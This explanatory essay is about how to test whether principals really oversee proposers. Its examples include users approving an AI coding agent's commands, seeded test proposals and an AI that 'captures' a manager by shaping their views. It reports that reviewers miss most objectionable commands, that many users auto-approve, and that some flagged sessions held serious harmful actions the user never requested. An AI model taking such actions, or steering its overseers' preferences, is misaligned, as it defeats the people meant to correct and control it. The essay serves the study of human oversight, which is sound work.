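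This result may not carry over fully to real use, where users approve 97% of permission requests. If they caught only 13.6% of objectionable commands and never refused an acceptable one, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all commands were objectionable. That is hard to believe if "objectionable" means dangerous, and Anthropic thinks most of the requests are for safe, routine commands. Either real users are better than the testers at spotting danger, or most of their refusals have other reasons, such as preferring a different approach. A reviewer can be much better at catching commands that are merely unwelcome than at catching dangerous ones.

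The earlier Anthropic post reported a 93% approval rate, so the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% between the two posts. By itself, this drop is as ambiguous as any other change in a veto rate.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. The company takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely than commands. Plans may also be wrong more often, and rejecting one is an easy way to ask for changes. Still, people who never read the plans would have little reason to reject so many. The same users may be attentive to plans and inattentive to commands, so an observer should test both by planting proposals that ought to be refused.

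This could be a sensible division of effort if the commands only carry out a plan the user has already revised. But a dangerous command often wouldn't be part of that plan.

Some users no longer review commands at all. By June 2026, nearly half of the tool's command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. The 97% approval rate excludes commands that run in these ways, because nobody is asked about them.

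Anthropic also had an AI model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, grading the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the model found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Users had let these actions through in real work, where they had something to lose. But these sessions already looked suspicious, so the 6.3% can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general.

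### Measuring one reviewer

An employer may want to know whether a particular reviewer is attentive, and one seed per person is not enough to show this. Airports have long dealt with this problem, and many use threat image projection, a system that inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image.

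Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these seeds, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many seeds it takes to distinguish good screeners from worse ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. If a certain number of seeds gives a reliability of r, then k times as many give

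kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On average, 125 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. Reaching 0.8, the minimum that testing experts recommend when a score has consequences for the person, took 214 seeds, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, someone who approves 960 commands a day would see 125 seeds within a week, while a manager who decides 34 proposals a week would need more than two years. The number of seeds needed depends on how much reviewers differ. As the airport's screeners improved, or became familiar with the images, their scores clustered near the top, and the number of seeds needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

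They also checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items, and their odds of finding one rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in their score on the planted images. The scores are therefore a fair guide to who is good at the job. But screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, perhaps because some images look artificial, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

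In the covert tests, the odds of finding the item were about a third as high at medium complexity as in the simplest tests, and an eighth as high in the most complex. A detection rate therefore depends on how difficult the seeds are, and whoever chooses them can make a reviewer look attentive or careless.

### When objectionable proposals become rare

Some months after the hospital study's first stage, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms again in a laboratory session. Half of the cases were cancers, compared with about 1% in their daily work, even counting the planted ones. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had gone unnoticed the first time.

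Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancers are in ordinary screening. They acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways, but doubt that radiologists were less motivated when they believed they were examining real patients. The explanation is also consistent with a long series of laboratory experiments, many of them by Jeremy Wolfe, a co-author of the study, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

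People can miss very rare targets even more often. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Psychologists distinguish two ways a reviewer could get worse. The reviewer could lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from something harmless, or adopt a stricter criterion, demanding more evidence before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards reporting nothing, while sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift is probably smaller,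 because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects, a common sign that journals favoured striking results. People may also stop searching sooner when they don't expect to find anything.

These findings matter for anticipatory control because a proposer who anticipates the principal's objections rarely makes objectionable proposals. If residents' vigilance keeps a school board from ever asking for more than they will accept, the residents have little reason to keep looking for excess and may become worse at noticing it.

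A stricter criterion for refusal also makes the veto count harder to interpret. It reduces both correct and mistaken refusals, so vetoes become rarer even when the quality of the proposals hasn't changed.

The evidence doesn't suggest that rarity alone makes a careful reviewer careless. The radiologists still found 70% of the cancers when only about one case in a hundred had cancer. The detection rate late in a session of approving commands was far lower, at 5%, but fatigue, habit or indifference to a test project could all have contributed. If a proposer began to exploit the lapse, objectionable proposals would become more common and reviewers might start to notice them again, but the first one could already have done serious damage.

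### Reviewers who become stricter

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite effect. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. For some of them, unethical proposals became rarer partway through, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had accepted earlier. Those who kept seeing the same mix did not. In a simpler version, people who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call purple ones blue, even when offered money to be consistent.

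If principals behave like this, they become more demanding when someone correctly anticipates their objections, and residents whose board trims its budgets to suit them will object to smaller and smaller sums.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced much of the conflict to whether people are told if they were right. They repeated the experiment with the dots, cutting the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. Participants who received feedback after every answer became more reluctant to call a dot blue, as in the studies of rare targets, while those who received none became more willing. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often, while people with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they answer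 "yes" less often.

Most principals get little immediate feedback, but that doesn't necessarily favour the more hopeful result. The radiologists also seldom learn at once whether they were right about a scan, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards reporting nothing when they had feedback on every trial. They also cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the shift disappeared without feedback but did not reverse.

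The kind of task may matter too. A participant judging whether a dot is blue can see the whole dot, but a reviewer has to find a dangerous instruction in a long script before judging it. Reviewing a proposal involves both searching and judging, so the same person could overlook more hidden faults while becoming stricter about visible ones. Growing strictness would lead a principal to refuse borderline proposals they used to accept, so a principal who has refused nothing for years shows no sign of it.

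### Seeds that change the reviewer

If reviewers miss things because they are rare, planting more of them should help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among many Ls. Adding 50 seeds to 250 ordinary trials, with feedback after each seed, raised the share of the ordinary targets that students found. In a later experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every seed was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because they had begun to look first at shapes that resembled a T.

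A seeding programme therefore changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. This helps while the programme runs, but the result doesn't show how the reviewer performed beforehand or will perform afterwards. The letters were simple shapes with nothing in common. Becker and colleagues think seeds of several kinds might make people alert to a whole category, such as weapons, but nobody has yet shown this.

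A second reviewer can also be used to catch what the first one missed instead of measuring it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases against double screening and found that the planted cases did not give better sensitivity. With double screening, nobody has to guess in advance what the objectionable items will look like, but every item has to be read twice.

The experiments with letters suggest varying the planted commands widely when testing reviewers who approve an AI agent's commands. If a company plants only commands to delete files, its reviewers may become good at noticing deletions, but their high score would be a poor guide to whether they would refuse a command that sends the company's data to a stranger.

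## What happens when the principal's preferences change without warning?

An observer can test a principal by planting a proposal it would object to. An ordinary proposal can provide the same test if the principal changes its mind and the proposer carries on as before. For example, after a town's largest employer closes, residents who accepted last year's increase in the school budget may find the same increase too large this year. Such changes can test even voters and judges, to whom nobody can submit a sham budget or an invented warrant application.

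If the principal's preferences change without the proposer knowing, the proposals stay the same, and a principal who reads them will start to refuse some. A private change therefore tests whether the principal is reviewing the proposals. Announcing the change tests whether the proposer responds to the principal's preferences, because it can adjust before it submits anything. Its proposals should then shift with few or no vetoes.

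### A change the proposer doesn't know about

In the school-budget example, the board wants an increase of 100 but offers 80, the most that attentive residents with an ideal of 40 will accept. Suppose their ideal falls to 30 and the board doesn't hear of it. The most they will accept is now 60, but the board offers 80 again. The residents vote it down because 80 is 50 points from their new ideal, while no increase is only 30 points away.

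The board learns from the refusal only that 80 is too much. If it then proposes 70, the residents refuse again, and if it next proposes 60, they accept. A more reluctant board that came down five points at a time would be vetoed four times before it reached 60. After that, every budget passes and the voting record looks the same as it did before the employer closed, though the increase is 20 points smaller.

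The number of vetoes is a poor guide to how far the residents' preferences have moved, because it depends on how the board searches for the new limit. Residents can also veto strategically. If they veto 60 too, the board may conclude that they want an even lower limit and offer 50, which is closer to their ideal.

Some changes produce no vetoes at all. If the residents' ideal had risen to 45, the limit would have risen to 90 and the offer of 80 would have passed as usual, so neither the board nor an observer would have learned anything at first. A board whose own ideal is 40 can also miss a fall in the residents' ideal. It offers 40, and residents whose ideal has fallen to 30 approve it because they still prefer it to nothing.

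If the status quo is q and the proposer keeps offering x, above q, the offer becomes objectionable only when the principal's new ideal p′ satisfies

p′ < (x + q) / 2

With q at 0 and the ideal at 40, any fall in the ideal makes an offer of 80 objectionable, but an offer of 40 becomes objectionable only if the ideal falls below 20. An observer who sees no vetoes after a change must therefore check that the change put the current proposals outside the acceptable range, and preferably well outside it. Residents whose ideal slipped from 40 to 39 would be only 2 points worse off with 80 than with nothing, and even careful readers might not notice.

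### Reading the rise and fall in vetoes

For a principal who decides many proposals, the rise in the veto rate gives an estimate of the detection rate. Suppose a private change raises the share of objectionable proposals from π₀ to π₁, and the principal reads as carefully as before. It follows from the identity v = πd + (1 − π)f that

rise in veto rate = (π₁ − π₀) × (d − f)

The careful principal catches 80% of objectionable proposals and the careless one catches 2%, but each vetoes 4 proposals in 1,000. If a private change in preferences makes another 100 in every 1,000 objectionable, the careful principal's vetoes rise to about 84 and the careless one's to about 6. To use the formula, the observer needs an independent estimate of how many proposals the change affected. One way to get it is to have the principal write down its new position when it changes its mind, then compare a sample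 of proposals with that record.

Vetoes should become rarer as the proposer learns, but they would also become rarer if the reviewer got tired. The content of the proposals shows which has happened. Suppose a manager privately decides that the company must keep all its letters from clients, while the AI system that tidies the company's records keeps proposing to delete those letters.

| | First day | Tenth day, if the system has learned | Tenth day, if the manager has tired |
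|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals to delete client letters | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Refusals | 27 | 1 | 2 |

The veto counts on the tenth day are almost the same in both cases, but in one the manager has changed what the system proposes, and in the other the company is losing 28 batches of letters a day.

The observer should check the proposals even if no vetoes appear, because private changes in preference often leak. A board member who hears residents complaining in a shop may persuade the board to offer 60 straight away. An observer who thought the board knew nothing of the change might blame the lack of vetoes on the residents' inattention.

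A private change in preferences can also expose principals who rely on other people to read for them. McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* describes two kinds of congressional oversight that he and Thomas Schwartz distinguished. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for misbehaviour themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for the groups affected by an agency's decisions to complain. Legislators can control an agency through fire alarms without reading much, as long as the groups object to the same things as the legislators. If the legislators privately change their minds, the groups don't know there is anything new to complain about. The agency's proposals go through, and the legislators seem inattentive, although their system worked well until then.

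### A change the proposer does know about

If the residents announce before the board drafts its budget that they now want 30, a board that fears a veto will offer 60, and the residents will approve it. The fall in the offer from 80 to 60 is the evidence of control.

But an announced change doesn't show whether the residents are reading the budget. Suppose they stopped years ago and the board hasn't noticed. It will still cut its offer to 60 when they announce that they want less. If their ideal fell privately instead, the board would offer 80 and they would approve it. An observer needs the private test to know whether the residents will keep control once the board learns whether they read the budget.

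The table shows what the model predicts if the residents' ideal falls by 10, from 100 to 90 under capture and from 40 to 30 in the other cases.

| Condition | Offer before | After a private fall | After an announced fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory control | 80 | Residents refuse 80, and later offers settle at 60 | Board offers 60 |
| Inattention that the board has not noticed | 80 | Residents approve 80 | Board offers 60 |
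| Inattention that the board has noticed | 100 | Residents approve 100 | Board offers 100 |
| Shared preferences | 40 | Residents approve 40 | Board offers 40, or 30 if it is loyal |
| Capture | 100 | Residents approve 100 | Board offers 100 |
| Attention, with a veto that costs 20 | 100 | Residents refuse 100, and later offers settle at 80 | Board offers 80 |

The residents approve every offer in the last column, so the veto count after an announced change is zero in all six rows.

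A small fall in the residents' ideal doesn't distinguish capture or shared preferences from inattention that the board has noticed, because the residents approve the standing offer in all three cases and the board may not change it. A larger fall separates residents who read the budget from those who don't. If the residents' ideal fell privately to 15, the limit would be 30. Attentive residents would then refuse even the friendly board's offer of 40, and captured residents who still read the budget would refuse 100. Residents who don't read it would approve either offer.

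Such a large fall is less likely under capture, because the board influences what the residents want. If the residents learn about the town's finances mainly from the board, the board may be able to persuade them that the closure makes more spending on schools necessary.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The best-known attempt to interpret a real change of preferences in this way concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, investigated used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Congress seemed to take little notice until September 1979, when senators publicly attacked the commission. Over the next two years Congress stopped the rule on children's advertising, halted the most controversial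 investigations, and gave itself a veto over the commission's rules.

In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran argued that the Federal Trade Commission had been doing what Congress wanted, although many people had concluded that it had run wild while Congress wasn't looking. The usual evidence of neglect was that Congress held few oversight hearings, barely examined agencies' budgets and appointments, and knew little about what they did. But agencies that expect Congress to punish them for straying will rarely stray, so the more effective this threat, which Weingast and Moran called the "club behind the door", the less often Congress has to carry it out. Rare oversight is therefore consistent with both control and neglect.

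To tell control from disengagement, Weingast and Moran compared the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) choice of cases with the views of the senators who oversaw it. They measured those views by ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group that scores members of Congress on their votes. The ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. If the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee controlled the commission, a more liberal subcommittee should have led to more cases under newer consumer laws and fewer under older ones.

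Weingast and Moran's estimates for 1964 to 1976 fit this pattern. When the subcommittee's scores were higher, more of the commission's cases concerned truth in lending, which requires lenders to state the cost of credit, and fewer concerned the labelling of fur, wool and textiles or the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. This tests whether the mix of cases changed with the scores, rather than whether it matched the subcommittee's preferences at any one time. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), the full study, derives such predictions from a formal model of how policy changes with the legislature's preferences.

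After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its scores fell sharply over the following two years.

| Average ADA score | 1977 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 |
| Whole Senate | 46 | 38 |

Weingast and Moran attribute the 1979 clash to this change. The new subcommittee was reversing its predecessor's policy, and the commission had too many proceedings "in the pipeline" to adjust at once. They add that the commission's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, may have been stubborn or short-sighted. He had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee in the Senate and had written much of the legislation the commission was enforcing.

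### How much the clash proves

The statistical estimates end in 1976, before the shock, so they can't show how the commission responded to it. Weingast and Moran use them to predict that a fall of 31 points would drastically reduce the share of truth-in-lending cases. But for most of the earlier period the subcommittee scored well above the Senate average, which stayed close to 46. A score of 26 was probably far below anything in their data, and the relationship they estimated from liberal subcommittees may not hold for a conservative one.

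The dates also don't fit well with the idea that a sudden change of members caused the shock. The new subcommittee was in place in 1977, when it still averaged 57, 11 points above the Senate as a whole. Most of the swing came later. Either the membership changed again or the same senators began to vote differently, perhaps because of something that also affected the commission.

Both accounts of the FTC predict the vetoes of 1979, since Congress would have imposed sanctions either once it stopped neglecting the commission or, if it had been in control all along, once its preferences changed. The years before 1977 are more informative. Weingast and Moran report that most of the rules criticized in 1979 had begun in Congress or after pressure from it. As late as 1977, members of Congress were complaining that the commission moved too slowly, which they would hardly have done if they had been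 neglecting it.

These facts count against neglect, but they don't establish anticipatory control, because the commission may have shared the old subcommittee's aims. The clash looks more like what happens when a friendly proposer's principal changes its mind. The subcommittee's membership was public, so the change was closer to an announced one than a private one. A proposer who feared a veto should therefore have adjusted, while one who believed in its policies might have pressed on and been refused. Pertschuk's career makes it plausible that the commission pressed on out of belief. Anticipatory control fits the clash only if the commission tried to adjust but couldn't do so quickly enough.

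New proceedings are a better test of this than old ones, because the commission could still decide not to begin them. In *Rules Without Reason*, Muris counted the major rule-making proceedings that the commission began after a 1975 law confirmed its power to make rules for whole industries. It began sixteen within fifteen months and three more before the end of 1978. Between then and the time Muris wrote, it began only one important proceeding.

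The fifteen months were over by the spring of 1977 at the latest, so the slowdown started before most of the fall in the subcommittee's scores. This timing casts doubt on the first impression that the commission had learned its limits. It may have been too busy with its sixteen proceedings to start many more. Muris looked for an explanation in the outcomes of the first nineteen proceedings, only five of which had led to final rules. A commission that found rule-making slow and unrewarding might have given it up whatever the senators wanted.

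### The critics and the reply

Later in 1982 Regulation, the magazine that had published the article, printed two objections and a reply in its letters column, under the heading "Congress and the FTC". Paul Chassy, of Catholic University's law school, thought ADA scores were too crude. He argued that the new subcommittee chairman, Wendell Ford, may have had a low score but had a good record on consumer protection and had supported the commission in the past. Chassy also gave other reasons for the changes in the commission's cases. He said Robinson-Patman cases fell mainly because a chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, had left, and consumer cases fell because the commission had switched from suing individual companies to writing general rules. That switch would look like a retreat in a count of cases, although one rule can affect a whole industry.

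Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, who had written a book about the commission, objected that the study looked almost entirely at one Senate subcommittee and left out the House. The subcommittee's turnover also coincided with more skilful business lobbying, growing dislike of the commission across the political spectrum, and declining public faith in regulation. Any of these could have led to the clash. Katzmann thought the commission's staff, their professional standards, and the rivalry between its lawyers and economists also mattered.

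In their reply in Regulation, Weingast and Moran accepted that such internal factors influence decisions, but asked how those factors could explain why the mix of cases changed from year to year. Their larger study had found the mix sensitive to even small changes in the subcommittees' composition. Their question is a fair objection to any explanation based on unchanging habits. It has less force against explanations based on a chairman's departure or a new approach to enforcement, which also happened at particular times. Thirteen years also provide few annual observations, so a coincidental match between two trends could easily be mistaken for cause and effect.

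The two sides agreed on more than the exchange suggests. Katzmann wrote that Congress seldom used its oversight powers for most of the 1970s because its committees thought the commission was doing well, and that the commission had mostly stayed within what it believed Congress wanted. The two sides still disagreed about why the commission had stayed within those limits.

Others question whether Congress was quiet. Mitchell's (1984) doctoral dissertation, *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983*, found that Congress oversaw the commission thoroughly. If so, the FTC is a weaker example of a principal who controls an agency while seeming to ignore it, though the argument that rare oversight is ambiguous would still be correct.

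### Moe's objection

The political scientist Terry Moe published a broader critique of the theory of "congressional dominance" in 1987. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, quote his remark that this kind of control "may make legislators happy" but explains little about why agencies behave as they do. An agency can satisfy Congress for reasons that have little to do with it. If control means dependence, satisfied legislators are in control only if the agency would have acted differently had they wanted something else.

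Whittington and Carpenter add that Congress may merely acquiesce in what presidents and agencies start on their own authority. For each reform, they ask whether it would have happened at the same time and in the same form if the executive had not acted unprompted. This is the same counterfactual comparison, except that they remove the executive's initiative.

*Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?* (Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty, 2005) recounts the commission's history in a way that fits this view. In 1969 two reports, one by a group organised by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and one by the American Bar Association, described the commission as unable or unwilling to enforce the law. President Nixon endorsed the Bar Association's report and called for the commission's revival. Its new leadership dismissed eighteen attorneys, and a period of activism followed. Congress could have blocked these moves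 but didn't, and some of its members saw electoral advantage in championing consumers.

On this account, the president's appointees changed the commission and Congress went along. The liberal senators may still have encouraged the change, as evidence of their prodding suggests. But a correlation between the commission's cases and the senators' scores can't show how much less activist the commission would have been with the same people running it and a different subcommittee overseeing it.

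An agency's lack of response is also harder to interpret when it has several principals. The House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to overturn an agency's decision by law, so, as McCubbins points out, an agency can survive by pleasing just one of them. If a Senate subcommittee turns against an agency that the House still supports, the agency may decide it is safe and change nothing. It would be anticipating reactions correctly, but the subcommittee would have little control over it.

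### Seven agencies in the Carter and Reagan years

The change from President Carter to President Reagan in 1981 was a much clearer shock than the turnover of a subcommittee. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies and looked for changes after specific political events in the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven agencies responded. New political appointments had the most influence, ahead of changes in budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and administrative reorganisations.

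Both sides can use this result. An agency that responds to politicians isn't a runaway, and Weingast and Moran had listed appointments, a power the president shares with Congress, among the ways congressional committees exert influence. But if threats of punishment kept agencies in line, we might expect signals from Congress to matter more than they did. Moe's emphasis on the president also looks sound, because the president chooses whom to nominate.

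A principal can change what is proposed by appointing new people, even if those people don't adjust their proposals to avoid a veto. This may have happened with the fall in small rules under George W. Bush. A shift in proposals after new appointments is therefore weak evidence that the principal reviews what its appointees send. A better test would look at whether proposals shift when the principal's preferences change but the same people remain in charge of drafting.

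An agent's first response to the change may not last, either. adambrown.info's *Wood*, a set of study notes, summarises Wood's work on how the Environmental Protection Agency enforced the Clean Air Act, which used monthly counts of inspections and enforcement actions from 1977 to 1985. After Reagan replaced the agency's leaders with opponents of regulation, enforcement fell for a time, but the agency also pushed back hard against the president. These notes are a thin source, but the pattern they describe is a reason to keep watching, because someone who compared only the months just before and after the appointments might have concluded that the agency had obeyed.

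### Proposals already under way

Delay can make a willing proposer look defiant. Suppose an agency takes eighteen months to draft a rule and submits one rule a month. When the principal announces a change of preferences, eighteen rules designed for its old preferences are still being drafted. If the agency submits them all, the principal may veto rules for a year and a half, even though the agency began following the new preferences on the first day.

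An observer can tell whether the proposer is adjusting by dating each proposal from when the proposer began it. If the proposer is adjusting, almost all objectionable proposals should come from work it began before the announcement, but if it is ignoring the change, work it began afterward should be just as objectionable. For the same reason, it helps that Acs and Cameron counted the rules that agencies began rather than those they finished.

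But an agency can still withdraw or rewrite unfinished rules it began before the change. If it submits all eighteen unchanged, it has chosen to avoid that effort. How much it revises shows how seriously it takes the principal's wishes, especially if some rules would be easy to change.

A proposer may also wait because it doubts that the change will last. A school board that expects the factory to reopen might put off cutting its plans for a year and accept a veto. If it lowers its offers once the factory has clearly gone for good, it was anticipating the residents' reactions all along but misjudged how long the change would last.

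### Changing instructions at random times

Dating proposals doesn't rule out other causes that may arrive with the change, which is the problem Katzmann raised. Business lobbying in the late 1970s could have moved the senators and the commission at the same time. A comparison group helps if the other causes affect it equally. An observer might compare the FTC with an agency that faced the same lobbying and public mood but whose overseers had not changed their views. Such agencies may be hard to find.

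A principal who gives frequent instructions can do better by deliberately changing them at random times. A manager might pick one of the next fifty weeks at random and, from then on, ask the people or AI system drafting proposals to archive old invoices instead of deleting them. Because the week is chosen at random, other influences on the proposals are no more likely to change then than in any other week. If the instruction has no effect, the largest weekly shift in how the proposals treat invoices has a 1 in 50 chance of falling in the chosen week. If the manager makes two such changes in the same period and neither has an effect, the chance that the two largest shifts fall in those two weeks is 1 in 1,225.

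To test the reviewers as well, the manager can at first announce some policy changes only to the staff who approve the proposer's work. If those staff keep approving deletions that the company no longer wants, they are probably not reading the proposals. They might instead have missed the notice, so the manager should ask them afterwards what the policy is. The company should also keep copies of the files, because the proposals are real and some unwanted deletions may go through.

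The changes should be small enough to cause little trouble but large enough to make current proposals clearly objectionable. They should also be rare, because a board that expects frequent changes may propose only what is sure to pass. Suppose the residents' ideal is equally likely to be 30, 40 or 50 in any year and the board can't find out which. The most they will accept is then 60, 80 or 100. An offer of 60 always passes and leaves the board 40 points from its own ideal. An offer of 80 passes two times in three and leaves it about 47 points away on average, while an offer of 100 leaves it about 67 points away on average. The board therefore asks for 60 every year, and attentive residents always approve it.

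The residents are better off than when the board knew their ideal was 40 and offered 80. But the test no longer works, because the board has left enough margin that no private change within the usual range produces a veto. If the board had thought there was only a one in ten chance that the ideal had fallen from 40 to 30, it would have kept offering 80, and the fall would have led to a veto.

### Changing an AI agent's instructions midway

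With an AI agent, an observer can copy a session halfway through and continue the copies under different conditions. The copies share everything up to that point, including the files the agent has read and the plans it has made, so any systematic difference afterwards must come from the conditions. In the invented example below, each branch contains 200 copies of a session in which an agent tidies a company's records.

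| What happens at the halfway point | Copies that next propose deleting client letters | Copies that still propose it ten steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60% | 60% |
| The manager announces that the company must keep them | 8% | 5% |
| The manager says nothing but refuses every such deletion | 60% | 20% |

The announcement lowers the rate by 52 points at once. In the branch with silent refusals, the rate starts at the old level, as it must if the change is private, and then falls by 40 points as the agent learns. If the rate in that branch had stayed at 60%, the agent would have been following explicit instructions but learning nothing from vetoes. A manager who expected it to infer limits from past refusals would then be relying on an ability it lacked.

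The agent may have listed 500 files to delete before the principal's preferences changed. It might leave client letters off any new list but keep working through the old one, so the observer should count the two lists separately, as with an agency's unfinished rules. If the agent applied the new instruction only to new plans, most of the letters would be unprotected.

The observer should also look at what the agent stops proposing. An agent that has seen only refusals knows which deletions the manager turned down but not why. It may stop proposing to delete anything, and the vetoes will disappear just as they would if it had understood the manager's reasons. The observer can include some files the manager would still be glad to delete, such as duplicate invoices, and check whether the agent still proposes deleting them.

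## How can a captured principal be recognised?

The tests so far compare the proposals with what the principal wants, and they assume that the principal formed those wishes independently, which a captured principal did not. In the school-budget example, the board has persuaded residents who once wanted an increase of 40 to want 100. The residents read the budget closely, so the time they spend on it looks healthy. They would accept anything from 0 to 200, so they would refuse a seeded proposal of 250. The board offers 100, which is what they say they want.

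A seeded proposal would expose the capture only if the observer judged it by the residents' old preferences. The residents would have refused an increase of 90 when their ideal was 40, and now they would approve it. But they could reply that they have simply changed their minds, so the observer has to find out what changed their preferences.

### Dahl's chameleon

Dahl met a version of this problem in 1957. With March and another colleague, he had ranked 34 American senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. In simplified form, the measure was

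influence = P(Senate passes a bill, given that the senator supports it) − P(Senate passes a bill, given that the senator opposes it)

The researchers needed each senator's position before the vote, but nobody kept a systematic record of that, so they used the senator's own vote instead. Dahl pointed out a flaw in this substitute, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator might take no position in advance, guess which side will win and vote with it. If the guesses are always right, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0, so the senator gets the highest possible score without having influenced anyone.

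Dahl called a senator who copies one powerful colleague a satellite. The ranking put Senators George and Hoey in the top group on both foreign policy and taxation. Hoey would have ranked just as high if he had merely followed George, though Dahl had no evidence that he did.

A captured principal, or chameleon, is one whose views follow the proposals. Suppose an AI system recommends deleting 50 types of company record and archiving another 50, and the manager adopts its view each time. An observer who compares the proposals with the manager's final opinions will find that the system always proposes deletion when the manager favours it and never when the manager doesn't. By Dahl's later definition of control, which compares proposals under different preferences, the manager seems to score 1, meaning full control, although the true figure may be zero.

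Reversing the manager's instructions in a trial run may not reveal the problem either. The system might pass the trial by archiving records whenever the manager asks, even if it has already persuaded the manager not to ask in normal use.

Dahl's solution was to treat a chameleon as having done nothing and leave those votes out. This requires evidence of what people thought before the vote, which he doubted researchers could often get, even for a body as well documented as the Senate.

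### The standard of proof

Accusations of capture are most common against government regulators, who are supposed to control an industry but may come to serve it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that critics make this accusation too easily. They define capture as regulation that an industry, through its own "intent and action", repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things, which the table applies to the school board.

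| What the accuser must show | Evidence against the school board | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn | A survey from before the board's campaign, in which residents wanted 40 | The observer's own feeling that 100 is too much |
| A shift away from that interest and towards the special interest | The residents' ideal has moved from 40 to the board's 100 | The board likes the budget |
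| Action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift | Minutes in which the board plans a campaign, and a larger change among residents who saw it | The board had a motive |

Carpenter and Moss don't settle how to measure the public interest. Some people would use what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others economists' estimates of costs and benefits. When the question is whether a principal is in control, the natural substitute for the public interest is what the principal would want without the proposer's influence. The survey figure of 40 is only an estimate of that. If a school roof has started to leak since the survey, the residents might have wanted 60 without any campaign, and the board would be responsible for only 40 of the 60 points.

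Finding out who gains is not enough to meet the second requirement. As the economist Roger Noll warned, almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, adds that an agency's decisions may correlate with an industry's wishes because of ordinary representation, or because the industry and the public happen to want the same thing.

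An 1892 letter shows why motive isn't enough for the third. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older the commission got, Olney wrote, the more inclined it would be to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited this as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer predicted they would.

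They admit that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are currently more common. The American case that comes closest to meeting the standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the market. Even there, they consider the industry's action and intent hard to prove.

Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but a principal can lose control without anyone intending it. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put survey questions about American politics to three families of language model. The raw models' answers were mostly near the political centre, but after the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, all three families gave answers close to those of strong Democrats. Even if the developers did not plan this, users who adopted the assistants' opinions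 would be taking on views that the training had produced. An observer interested only in control can therefore ignore intent, but must still establish that the board caused the residents to change their minds, because they may have done so for unrelated reasons.

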